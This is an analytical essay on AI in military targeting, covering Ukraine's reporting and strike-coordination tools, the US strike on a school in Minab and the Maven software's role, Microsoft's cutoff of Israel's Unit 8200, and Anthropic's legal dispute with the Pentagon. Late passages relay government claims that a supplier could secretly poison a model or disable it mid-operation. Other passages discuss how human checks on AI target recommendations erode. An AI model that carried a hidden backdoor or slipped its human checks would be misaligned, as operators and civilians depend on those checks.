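A soldier who sees someone holding a phone cannot tell whether that person is reporting his position. In the first war crimes trial in Ukraine after the invasion, the court convicted a Russian soldier of shooting a civilian whom he suspected of doing so. HCSS's *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (2023) quotes a Russian soldier: "If someone had a phone – we were allowed to shoot them." The paper adds that a cynic might suspect the Russian authorities of planting the story as an excuse. The law does not allow soldiers to shoot someone merely for having a phone. Greipl and colleagues stress that soldiers must presume that a civilian with a phone is not taking part in hostilities, since he may be warning his family or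 recording a crime.

The ICRC worries most that soldiers will ignore this presumption and that civilians who never sent a report will die because of it. Greipl and colleagues advise states to keep civilians out of such work where feasible, and otherwise to enrol them in the armed forces or at least warn them of the risks. They also want extra limits on children's access to such apps.

DeGroote finds that e-Enemy does not warn users that they may become targets, probably because the government fears putting them off. The Economist reports that the chatbot tells users to delete the evidence from their phones, which helps if Russian soldiers search the phones but does not explain the legal risk. DeGroote also objects that e-Enemy is part of Diia, so a Russian attack on the chatbot could disable public services. He considers ePPO better in this respect because it is a separate app.

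Ukraine has good reason to want the reports, because low-flying Shahed drones are hard to detect on radar but people on the ground can hear them coming. Schmitt and Biggerstaff accept that the risk may be worth taking against an enemy that has shown no regard for civilians. But neither point justifies leaving out the warning, which would take one screen in the app and let people decide for themselves whether to report.

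### Whether people still check the targets

Ukraine's stated policy is that a human remains involved in decisions to attack. Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* (March 2025) reports the view of Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, that "killer robots" were not yet in use at the front. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) reports that Defence Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. The government-backed outlet also repeats a drone engineer's account of ten drones that attacked Russian soldiers two years earlier without human oversight. Those would have been autonomous weapons rather than decision support.

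Ukrainian officials expect the policy to come under pressure. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that AI could eventually work faster than people, so that involving them would slow decisions down (*Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). Others think this has already happened. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* examines what happens when an army nominally keeps human checks but has more targets than any operator can review. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls the requirement that a human approve every attack "effectively dead" and proposes making commanders responsible for choosing the program and the area where it may operate.

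The ministry counted 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, or about 8,300 a day, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). A central staff could not examine that many one by one, but thousands of crews share the work. Pilots still fly most of the drones, so someone is usually watching the target until just before impact. Andreasen found that experienced pilots often prefer to steer the final approach themselves because they hit more often than the automatic tracking does.

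This is good evidence that a person usually looks at a target, but weaker evidence that they look carefully. It would be more useful to know how often operators reject alerts from Avengers, and how many of the alerts they accept are wrong.

### Marking vehicles and scoring people

Delta's users mostly mark things that only an army uses. A howitzer is a military objective wherever it stands, and a second person can check the classification against the picture. An Israeli analyst could not check a Lavender score this way, because a photograph does not show whether a man belongs to Hamas. Checking by picture is less reliable when the target is a person on foot. Méheut and Konovalova describe a red frame appearing around a Russian soldier as he sprinted along a tree line. From above, a civilian running for cover might look much the same. They also describe a "kill zone" in which drones can hit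 anything that moves. If crews treated movement alone as proof that someone was a soldier, they would be carrying out signature strikes.

Ukrainian crews also have a better chance of discovering their mistakes. They upload videos of their strikes to Delta, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence technology programme, verify the results. Officers said that in Gaza nobody checked who had died in strikes on junior militants. But a "hit" in the Ukrainian figures means only that the drone struck its chosen target. If an operator classified a family car as military and a drone struck it, the strike would count as a hit unless someone rechecked the classification.

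Delay also harms Ukraine more than it harmed Israel when Israeli officers were choosing junior militants to bomb in their homes. A Russian howitzer left alone for 20 minutes may shell Ukrainian positions and drive away, whereas a man who sleeps at his family's house will often be there the next night. There is much less reason to hurry with the buildings that civilians report through e-Enemy, because a warehouse does not move and staff can send a drone to look at it before anyone fires.

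## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US target data still marked it as military about ten years after it had become a school. US planners were using Maven to propose and rank targets, so critics soon asked whether the software had caused the mistake.

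The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and had still not published it by late October. Most public information about the strike comes from anonymous officials, satellite images and groups that count the dead. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June, according to Radio Royal's *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe* (2026), he said "I don't think it was us". The evidence against this is strong. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, cites video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval site next door that day, and missile fragments that experts matched to the same weapon. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A US official told NPR in March that the US military's preliminary assessment also found the United States at fault.

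### A naval building that became a school

Yuan (袁, 2026) describes three satellite images of the site in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In 2013, the building and the base were in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows people playing in the yard.

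The Washington Post's own analysis of the images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, dates the wall to 2015 and identifies an outdoor play area on Google Earth from 2017. The New York Times, whose report ran in The Nightly as *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, noticed that the old watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink. The school had also been online for years. Collection, the first step of the targeting process, was not the problem, because the pictures existed and some were available to anyone with an internet connection.

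The school still had a connection with the Revolutionary Guard. An Associated Press (AP) article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, reports that more than 30 Iranian schools share the school's name and serve families with close ties to the Guard or other state bodies. Some pupils in Minab were children of officers at the base, while others came from the local Baluch minority. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active missile base.

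The school was still not a lawful target, because officers' children and their teachers are civilians. A more elaborate analysis of the site might not have helped. A photograph of the playground was better evidence than any pattern-of-life analysis, because the phone records of officers dropping off their children each morning would have looked much like those of officers arriving at work.

### A listing that nobody corrected

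The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a reference number, called a "basic encyclopedia" number, and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry.

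According to The Nightly, the agency's "target coding" still labelled the school as a military target when Central Command received it. Officers there used the data to create coordinates for the strike. One of the Post's sources said that the planners had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not tell whether the missiles had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it.

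The missiles that hit the school now seem to have landed where planners aimed them. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* concludes from the initial investigations that the school was itself the target of a precision strike, rather than being damaged in an attack on a neighbouring site.

A US official told the AP that an analyst in the US military system had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, or around 2019. Intelligence and military staffs did not share the finding widely enough, and the people who developed targets did not know of it. This was a failure in the second step, storing and linking, because nobody joined two records that belonged together.

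The Pentagon's no-strike list of protected places could also have exposed the error. If the school had been on it, staff checking the target would have had two contradictory records and a reason to look at a picture. Wes Bryant, who used to lead civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that people there knew the list was out of date. The centre, which Congress had ordered in 2022, was working on the list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then shrank the centre, and Bryant said the work stopped.

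The cuts were probably a smaller cause than some critics suggest. The wrong label had gone uncorrected for about seven years before the centre existed, and nobody has shown that its staff would have checked this school by February 2026. But the cuts did remove a chance to find the error when the military was about to use the data.

Reports claimed that only one person at Central Command still worked on preventing civilian harm. A spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied this but would not give the real number, according to the news site TribLIVE. On 13 May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had systematically failed to carry out its programme for reducing civilian harm, according to a ScheerPost opinion piece, *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026).

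### The warnings to check old entries

In July CNN reported that the military's databases had contained warnings about this kind of error. Yuan names two of the databases, MIDB and MARS. Both clearly indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets. Senior commanders went ahead anyway, which two of CNN's sources attributed to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

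CNN's sources said that Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards. They said the staff did not have time to update everything, so they began with "high-level" targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and were the most direct threat to US forces. Many "low-level" targets, including the school, still had old information when the war began, some of it ten years old.

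Checking the launchers first was sensible, because a launcher can move within a day and make its recorded coordinates useless, while a building stays where it is. But a building's use can change, and a strike on a fixed target could have waited until someone had time to check its entry. The planners gave the building in Minab low priority for verification, then struck it on the first morning. None of the published accounts explains why it had to be hit that day.

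These reports place the failure before a commander approves a target. Just Security places it in target development, the second phase of the US targeting cycle, when doctrine requires staff to consult all available intelligence rather than accept an existing label. Lawyers also review targets at several levels of command, but Just Security points out that these reviews would not have exposed the mistake if the lawyers worked from the same DIA label.

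Nobody has named the commander who approved the strike. A former senior defence official told the Post that approval usually comes from a three-star officer, or from someone higher if the target is sensitive. A school would be sensitive but a storage building on a naval base would not, so the wrong label could have lowered the rank needed to approve the strike and kept the approving officer from knowing that children were there. It would also have made the estimate of civilian harm too low, because a planner expects few civilians in a military store.

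### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to the AP, staff heard at about 9:40 a.m. that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools were closing. One father who lived nearby took his son away at once. He offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was coming. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

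The exact time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, but another father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told the Post that he reached the school at around 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. The number of missiles that struck the school is also unclear. Airwars' *USIR260228a* (2026), the monitoring group's entry on the strike, gives at least two, while Just Security describes three. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound.

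The interval between the missiles matters more than their number, because a gap of several minutes might have given somebody time to stop the later ones. Just Security reports that the principal moved the pupils into a prayer room after the first explosion and called their parents, and that the second missile then hit that room. That sequence must have taken several minutes. Karyanipak remembered only five or ten seconds between the first blast and the next two. He spoke in the presence of a media organisation with government ties, but his version makes the Americans look less callous, so he had no obvious reason to invent it. The AP and Airwars also found that the school called parents before the strike, because of the news from Tehran. The shorter interval seems more likely, though neither version is certain.

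The missiles came seconds apart, so the last useful chance to check the target was before launch. A ship fires Tomahawks at coordinates from a great distance, and its crew does not watch the target as a drone crew does. The sailors would have had to rely on people ashore to have checked it.

### How many people died

Early counts were higher than later ones. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). In March, NPR reported at least 165 deaths. The prosecutor in Minab eventually counted 156, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) by Crust News, a small outlet hostile to the Trump administration. Airwars identified 157 of the dead after months of comparing public records. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes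 Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The highest figure comes from Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN's Zachary Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| Who counted | Deaths | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab, in Crust News | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child |
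| Airwars | 157 identified, at most 168 | 123 children and 34 adults among those identified |
| UN mission, in EconoTimes | 157 | No breakdown |
| NPR, March | At least 165 | Many of them children |
| Iranian authorities, in Human Rights Watch | At least 175 | Scores of civilians |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

The number of children in the last row is probably the total death toll, misreported. The AP reports that state media soon gave a total of 168 dead, and this number became a national symbol. Iran's football team wore it on golden pins at the World Cup, and the delegation that negotiated with the United States called itself "Minab 168". The last row also includes only 14 adults, while Airwars identified 26 members of the school's staff alone. The counts by Airwars and the prosecutor are the best available, because they nearly agree and because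 an Iranian official had no reason to understate the toll.

Amnesty International USA cites official figures of 2,362 civilians killed in Iran between 28 February and 7 April, including 383 children. Even on the lower figures for the strike, almost a third of those children died at the school.

### The inquiries

According to Cohen, the military assesses a strike in three stages. The first two, which establish whether the weapon struck and damaged the intended target, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened. Nobody had ordered this third stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a notable strike.

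They also suggested a motive. In 2025 the DIA's third-stage assessment of US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites undermined Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them. The agency's director later lost his job. One source said that after Minab the Pentagon was "in damage control" and that its leaders did not want this to happen again.

A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. He said an independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, because the investigators should not come from any agency involved in the strike. This is reasonable, since the DIA would have been investigating an error in its own data, but it does not explain why Central Command let only a few officers see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed. Officers choosing other targets from the same database urgently needed to know what had gone wrong with this target.

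A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version in April. Central Command then kept it, and the same official said it needed more work because the failures went back years. In a letter of 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff, *Letter re Minab 7.13.26*, 2026), senators demanded the full report within a week, and a public version. Hegseth had said the report would appear "when the appropriate time is right". After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its actions in less than a month.

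In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers were holding the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. According to Crust News, Bloomberg said the report found flawed intelligence, outdated images and an overreliance on AI. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. These are the most specific public claims about the software's role, but they are second-hand, and outsiders have not been able to read the report. On 6 December the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026) that a lawsuit had been filed over the strike.

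### What the number of targets shows about checking

By 11 March, according to the Post, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets in Iran, or about 460 a day. Stanley's total of 13,000 in 38 days implies that the rate then fell to about 290 a day. Israel had hit another 3,400 targets by 11 March. An Airwars analysis cited by the AP found that the attackers struck more sites in the opening days than at the start of any recent US or Israeli campaign, including the one in Gaza.

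If a force strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the average gap between strikes is 86 seconds. This doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. It would equal the review time if one person checked every target on the day of the attack, without a break or any earlier preparation.

But many people work at once. If 200 analysts each spent an eight-hour shift on those 1,000 targets, they could spend a total of 96 minutes on each one. Much of the work is also done earlier. The United States had been developing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli army said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" finding sites. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, which left much less time for these. Unlike the claim about Maven's 20 users, the figures for Iran do not include how many people checked the targets.

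Even if the average time spent per target were known, it would not show how well each target was checked. A staff could average 96 minutes per target by spending three hours on half of the list and a few minutes on the rest. Checking the school also needed very little time, since an analyst who opened the image from December 2025 might have seen the playground well within 86 seconds. Outsiders would need the date of the newest image that anyone looked at before approving each target, which should be in the target's folder.

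The campaign's speed still mattered, because it created the shortage of staff. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Another thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working inside Central Command.

### Software, database or command

One explanation is that the software was at fault. The Post reports that Maven suggested targets for the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. If Bloomberg's account is right, the school was among Maven's suggestions. Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to the Post.

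The school's wrong label was much older than the war. Nothing public suggests that Maven misclassified an image of the school as a depot, the kind of mistake it made with drone video in Somalia. A former senior official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, and officials told reporters early on that an AI tool was unlikely to be the source of the error. Just Security suggests that Maven may have used the DIA's old label to produce a ranked recommendation, with exact coordinates, that looked like fresh analysis. The officer who received it would have had no sign that it was based only on a record from before 2016.

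"Overreliance on AI" could describe at least two different mistakes here. The staff may have treated Maven's recommendation as extra evidence that the building was military. Or they may have known that the data were old and assumed that the software would exclude anything doubtful. Correcting the first mistake requires a screen that shows each label's source and age, while better training might correct the second.

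Outdated information in the database is another possible cause. Just Security compares Minab with the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which reportedly resulted from an outdated map. That happened long before Maven, so old data can cause such a strike without any machine-learning software. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who led Maven in its early years, told the Post that getting current and accurate data into the model had always been the biggest challenge.

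But databases normally contain errors. No agency can keep thousands of entries up to date every week, so the databases marked entries that staff needed to recheck. If CNN's sources are right, this safeguard worked as intended and commanders decided to bypass it. This makes failure of command the most convincing of the three explanations, because the commanders chose speed even though they knew the data were old and could have postponed the low-level targets.

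CNN's account warrants caution because its sources are anonymous, and some may work for the intelligence agencies that would take the blame if the database were the main cause. It is also unclear what the commanders saw. If Maven imported the entries without their warnings, a commander might have known in general that the Iranian data were old without seeing any warning beside this target. The software's designers would then share the blame, but not if the warnings were on the screen and someone dismissed them.

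Admiral Cooper said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Retired general David Petraeus, who once ran Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab too. Both are probably right, but that does not rule out the software as a cause, because a person can make the final decision based only on a label from an earlier decade. The strike might also have gone differently without Maven. Planners who prepared targets by hand might have needed weeks to get to a low-level building in Minab, and might have examined it in the process. This is speculation, but the Post's sources credited the combination of Maven and Claude with turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

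### Whether the strike was a war crime

In September the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. As Crust News reports, the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and wrote that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that the report was not credible.

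Lawyers distinguish a breach of the law of war from a war crime, and a breach is much easier to establish. Human Rights Watch points to the duty to verify targets where feasible, and checking this one was clearly feasible. The building did not move, US planners chose when the war began, and ordinary satellite images showed a school. Just Security adds that US practice excuses an attack if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. The attackers plausibly acted in good faith, but a belief based on data that the military's own systems marked as out of date is difficult to call reasonable.

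The Asser Institute explains that an attack is a war crime only if it is wilfully directed at civilians or civilian objects, or is indiscriminate. Just Security argues that even gross negligence does not meet this standard under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. The United States does not belong to the court. Just Security also considers a commander unlikely to be liable unless someone had specifically warned him that the target was misclassified.

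CNN's reporting on the warnings, which became public in July, strengthens the case against the commanders but does not fully meet that condition. The warnings reportedly concerned the age of the data on many targets. A commander who ignored them knew that some of the targets might be wrong, but not that this one was a school. The mission's phrase, "beyond mere negligence", seems to describe this state of mind, and the dispute is over whether it is enough. The lesser charge of dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, would avoid this problem. Just Security considers it more realistic because a prosecutor would only have to show that a particular person had a duty to check the data and negligently failed to do so. Investigators would first have to identify that person, which could be difficult because the entry had been wrong for about ten years.

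### What changes to the software could repair

In their letter, the senators asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent another such strike. The events in Minab suggest several changes to Maven and to the review of targets, and how much each would help.

As the simplest safeguard, Maven could block a fixed target from reaching a commander until an analyst had attached a recent image and signed for it. In February the military already had warnings, and commanders bypassed them. A block that a senior officer could lift with one click would not be very different. It would work better if a named officer had to give a reason for lifting it for each target. Doing this hundreds of times would be slow and would leave a record for investigators, which is also why commanders in a hurry would dislike it.

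Software could also compare old and new images of every site on the list. Between 2013 and 2016 the compound in Minab gained a fence and new entrances, and such changes are fairly easy to detect. Analysts would have to review a long list of altered sites, most of them still military. The software would also miss changes that are not visible from above, such as a barracks that now houses refugees. This could do harm if officers took the absence of an alert as proof that somebody had checked the building.

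The analyst's discovery around 2019 calls for a different fix, which is to attach analysts' notes to the target's reference number so that anyone who opens the entry sees them. This would cost little compared with Maven's budget, and of all the changes it seems the most likely to have saved the school, since the US government already had the correct information. But it works only if an analyst has looked at the site. The no-strike list also depends on people to maintain it, and Bryant said that those who remained at his old office had no budget.

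## Suppliers that set limits, Microsoft and Anthropic

Armed forces get much of their software from companies that also serve ordinary businesses, and those companies can write limits into their contracts. Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, while Microsoft and Anthropic each tried to keep a military customer but forbid certain uses. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's Unit 8200, which had stored Palestinians' phone calls in bulk on Microsoft's servers. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Neither refusal covered software that proposes targets for a person to approve.

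### The archive of Palestinian phone calls

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, once had room on its own servers for the calls of only tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for giving the unit a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The unit then began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation with Local Call and The Guardian. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

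The reporters spoke to 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. The documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of other army units rent space from Microsoft, so outsiders don't know how much of the data was phone calls. Even if only a tenth was, that would be about 20 million hours of calls, or 2,300 years of continuous audio.

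Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025), which summarises The Guardian's version, reports that the unit used the calls to identify bombing targets. It adds that the military used the archive to blackmail and detain people, and to justify killings afterwards. The sources +972 quoted gave no example of a call that led to a particular strike. The evidence that the archive contributed to strikes is fairly good, but, as with Hayden's remark about metadata, it is unclear whether officers used it to decide whom to strike or only to locate people they had already chosen.

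Several of the sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by picking up people talking about attacks. But a bulk archive also contains something suspicious about many innocent people. One officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive was where "they find the excuse".

Suppose one innocent call in 10,000 contains something that sounds incriminating, such as a bad joke. Someone who makes five innocent calls a day for two years makes 3,650 calls, with about a 31% chance that at least one sounds incriminating. An officer who searches the archive for evidence against a man he already suspects will therefore often find some, whether or not the man is guilty.

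### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft at first rejected the report. It said it had never known that the unit was using its services to monitor civilians, that its relationship with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. An earlier review had found "no evidence to date" that the army had used Azure to harm people in Gaza.

The company then opened a second review. On 25 September 2025 its vice chair, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting, including information on the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, which Smith did not name. It kept its cybersecurity work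 for Israel. The Israeli army had said in August that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's account.

Smith gave mass surveillance as the reason. He wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country, and that its standard terms of service forbid this use. The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* reports that the company also does not allow the use of its technology to identify military targets. Smith did not mention airstrikes or targets, or accuse the unit of breaking that rule.

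This may be because bulk storage was much easier to establish than targeting. Microsoft does not open customers' files in such investigations, so its staff examined the company's own accounts, documents and emails. Those records can show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data, but not that an officer played a particular call before proposing a target.

A rule against mass surveillance also limits how many people the customer monitors, but not what happens to them. If Unit 8200 had kept only its suspects' calls, it could have continued using those calls to choose targets without doing what Smith objected to.

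The effect on the archive was probably small. The Guardian, in extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), reported that the unit moved the data out within days of the August investigation and planned to transfer it to Amazon. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups called on Microsoft to suspend all business activities that contribute to grave abuses by the Israeli military. The US digital rights group EFF welcomed Microsoft's step and reported that neither Google nor Amazon had substantively answered its questions about their human rights promises. One company's refusal can delay a military customer and cost it money, but it won't end the surveillance if a competitor accepts the work.

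### A language model trained on intercepted speech

Nobody can listen to an archive this large, so the unit needs software to search it. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 was training its own large language model on intercepted conversations. One source said the training material contained 100 billion words of Arabic. Existing models could handle formal written Arabic but not the spoken dialects. OpenAI had refused to let the unit install its model on an internal offline system, but the army has since used an OpenAI model bought through Azure.

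Officers would be able to ask such a model whether two people had ever met and get an answer drawn from many sources. Dull conversations are as useful for training it as suspicious ones. A security source gave the example of a man phoning to say he is waiting outside the school, which has no intelligence value but is "gold" for the model. Much of the training material for a tool that may later help identify suspects therefore comes from people who are not suspected of anything.

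The officer who presented himself as the project's leader said in a 2024 lecture that his team had first imagined software that would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and "predict who the next terrorist will be". Software that did this would be nominating targets. But the model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 could not establish whether the army had begun using it. The unit was already using smaller language models, mainly in the West Bank, to flag people whose words suggested "troublemaking", which usually led to an arrest rather than an airstrike.

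Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, warned that language models often give answers that make no sense. If the model invented a meeting between two men, that could be more dangerous than an inflated score from Lavender, because the model would state the meeting as a fact, while a score looks like an estimate. The officer could catch the mistake by playing the original call, but only if the software shows which call the answer came from.

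### The two uses Anthropic refused

The US military began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its terms were looser than those for the public and permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

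The dispute began that autumn. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. He argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would not protect Americans enough. He objected to autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake could be grave. A better model might remove his objection to autonomous warfare, but it would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

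On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that if the company refused he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

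Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out, so it could keep using the model in the war with Iran, which began the following morning.

### The case against supplier limits

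The government's main argument is that Congress and the courts determine what is lawful, elected leaders choose among the lawful options, and a company that forbids some of those options replaces their judgement with its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but does not accept that a supplier of critical AI should keep control over lawful military uses.

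This argument has merit. "Mass surveillance" has no precise boundary, and an officer should not have to guess during an operation how a company would interpret it. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, the military would have to keep track of dozens of lists. Voters also can't remove a supplier's chief executive, as they can a president.

However, the argument justifies buying from another supplier, which the Pentagon could do. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

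The second argument was about security. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that this referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits.

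If Michael's account of the meeting is right, the Pentagon had good reason to reject that procedure, because a commander facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. But the two sides could have written the exceptions into the contract, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

### Two rulings on the designation

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She held that this definition covers hidden attacks but not open disagreement over a contract.

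Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had given the company no chance to respond first. Michael had complained in his memo that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

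During the case, the government also stopped arguing that Anthropic might shut Claude off mid-operation and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a later version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

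A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Rao, and Judge Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job and that he had stayed within the law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

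At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply equally to the language models of Anthropic's competitors. The two courts seem to have disagreed mainly about how far judges may question a defence secretary's distrust of a supplier. Lin examined the secretary's reasons and concluded they were a pretext, while the majority in Washington largely left the decision to him.

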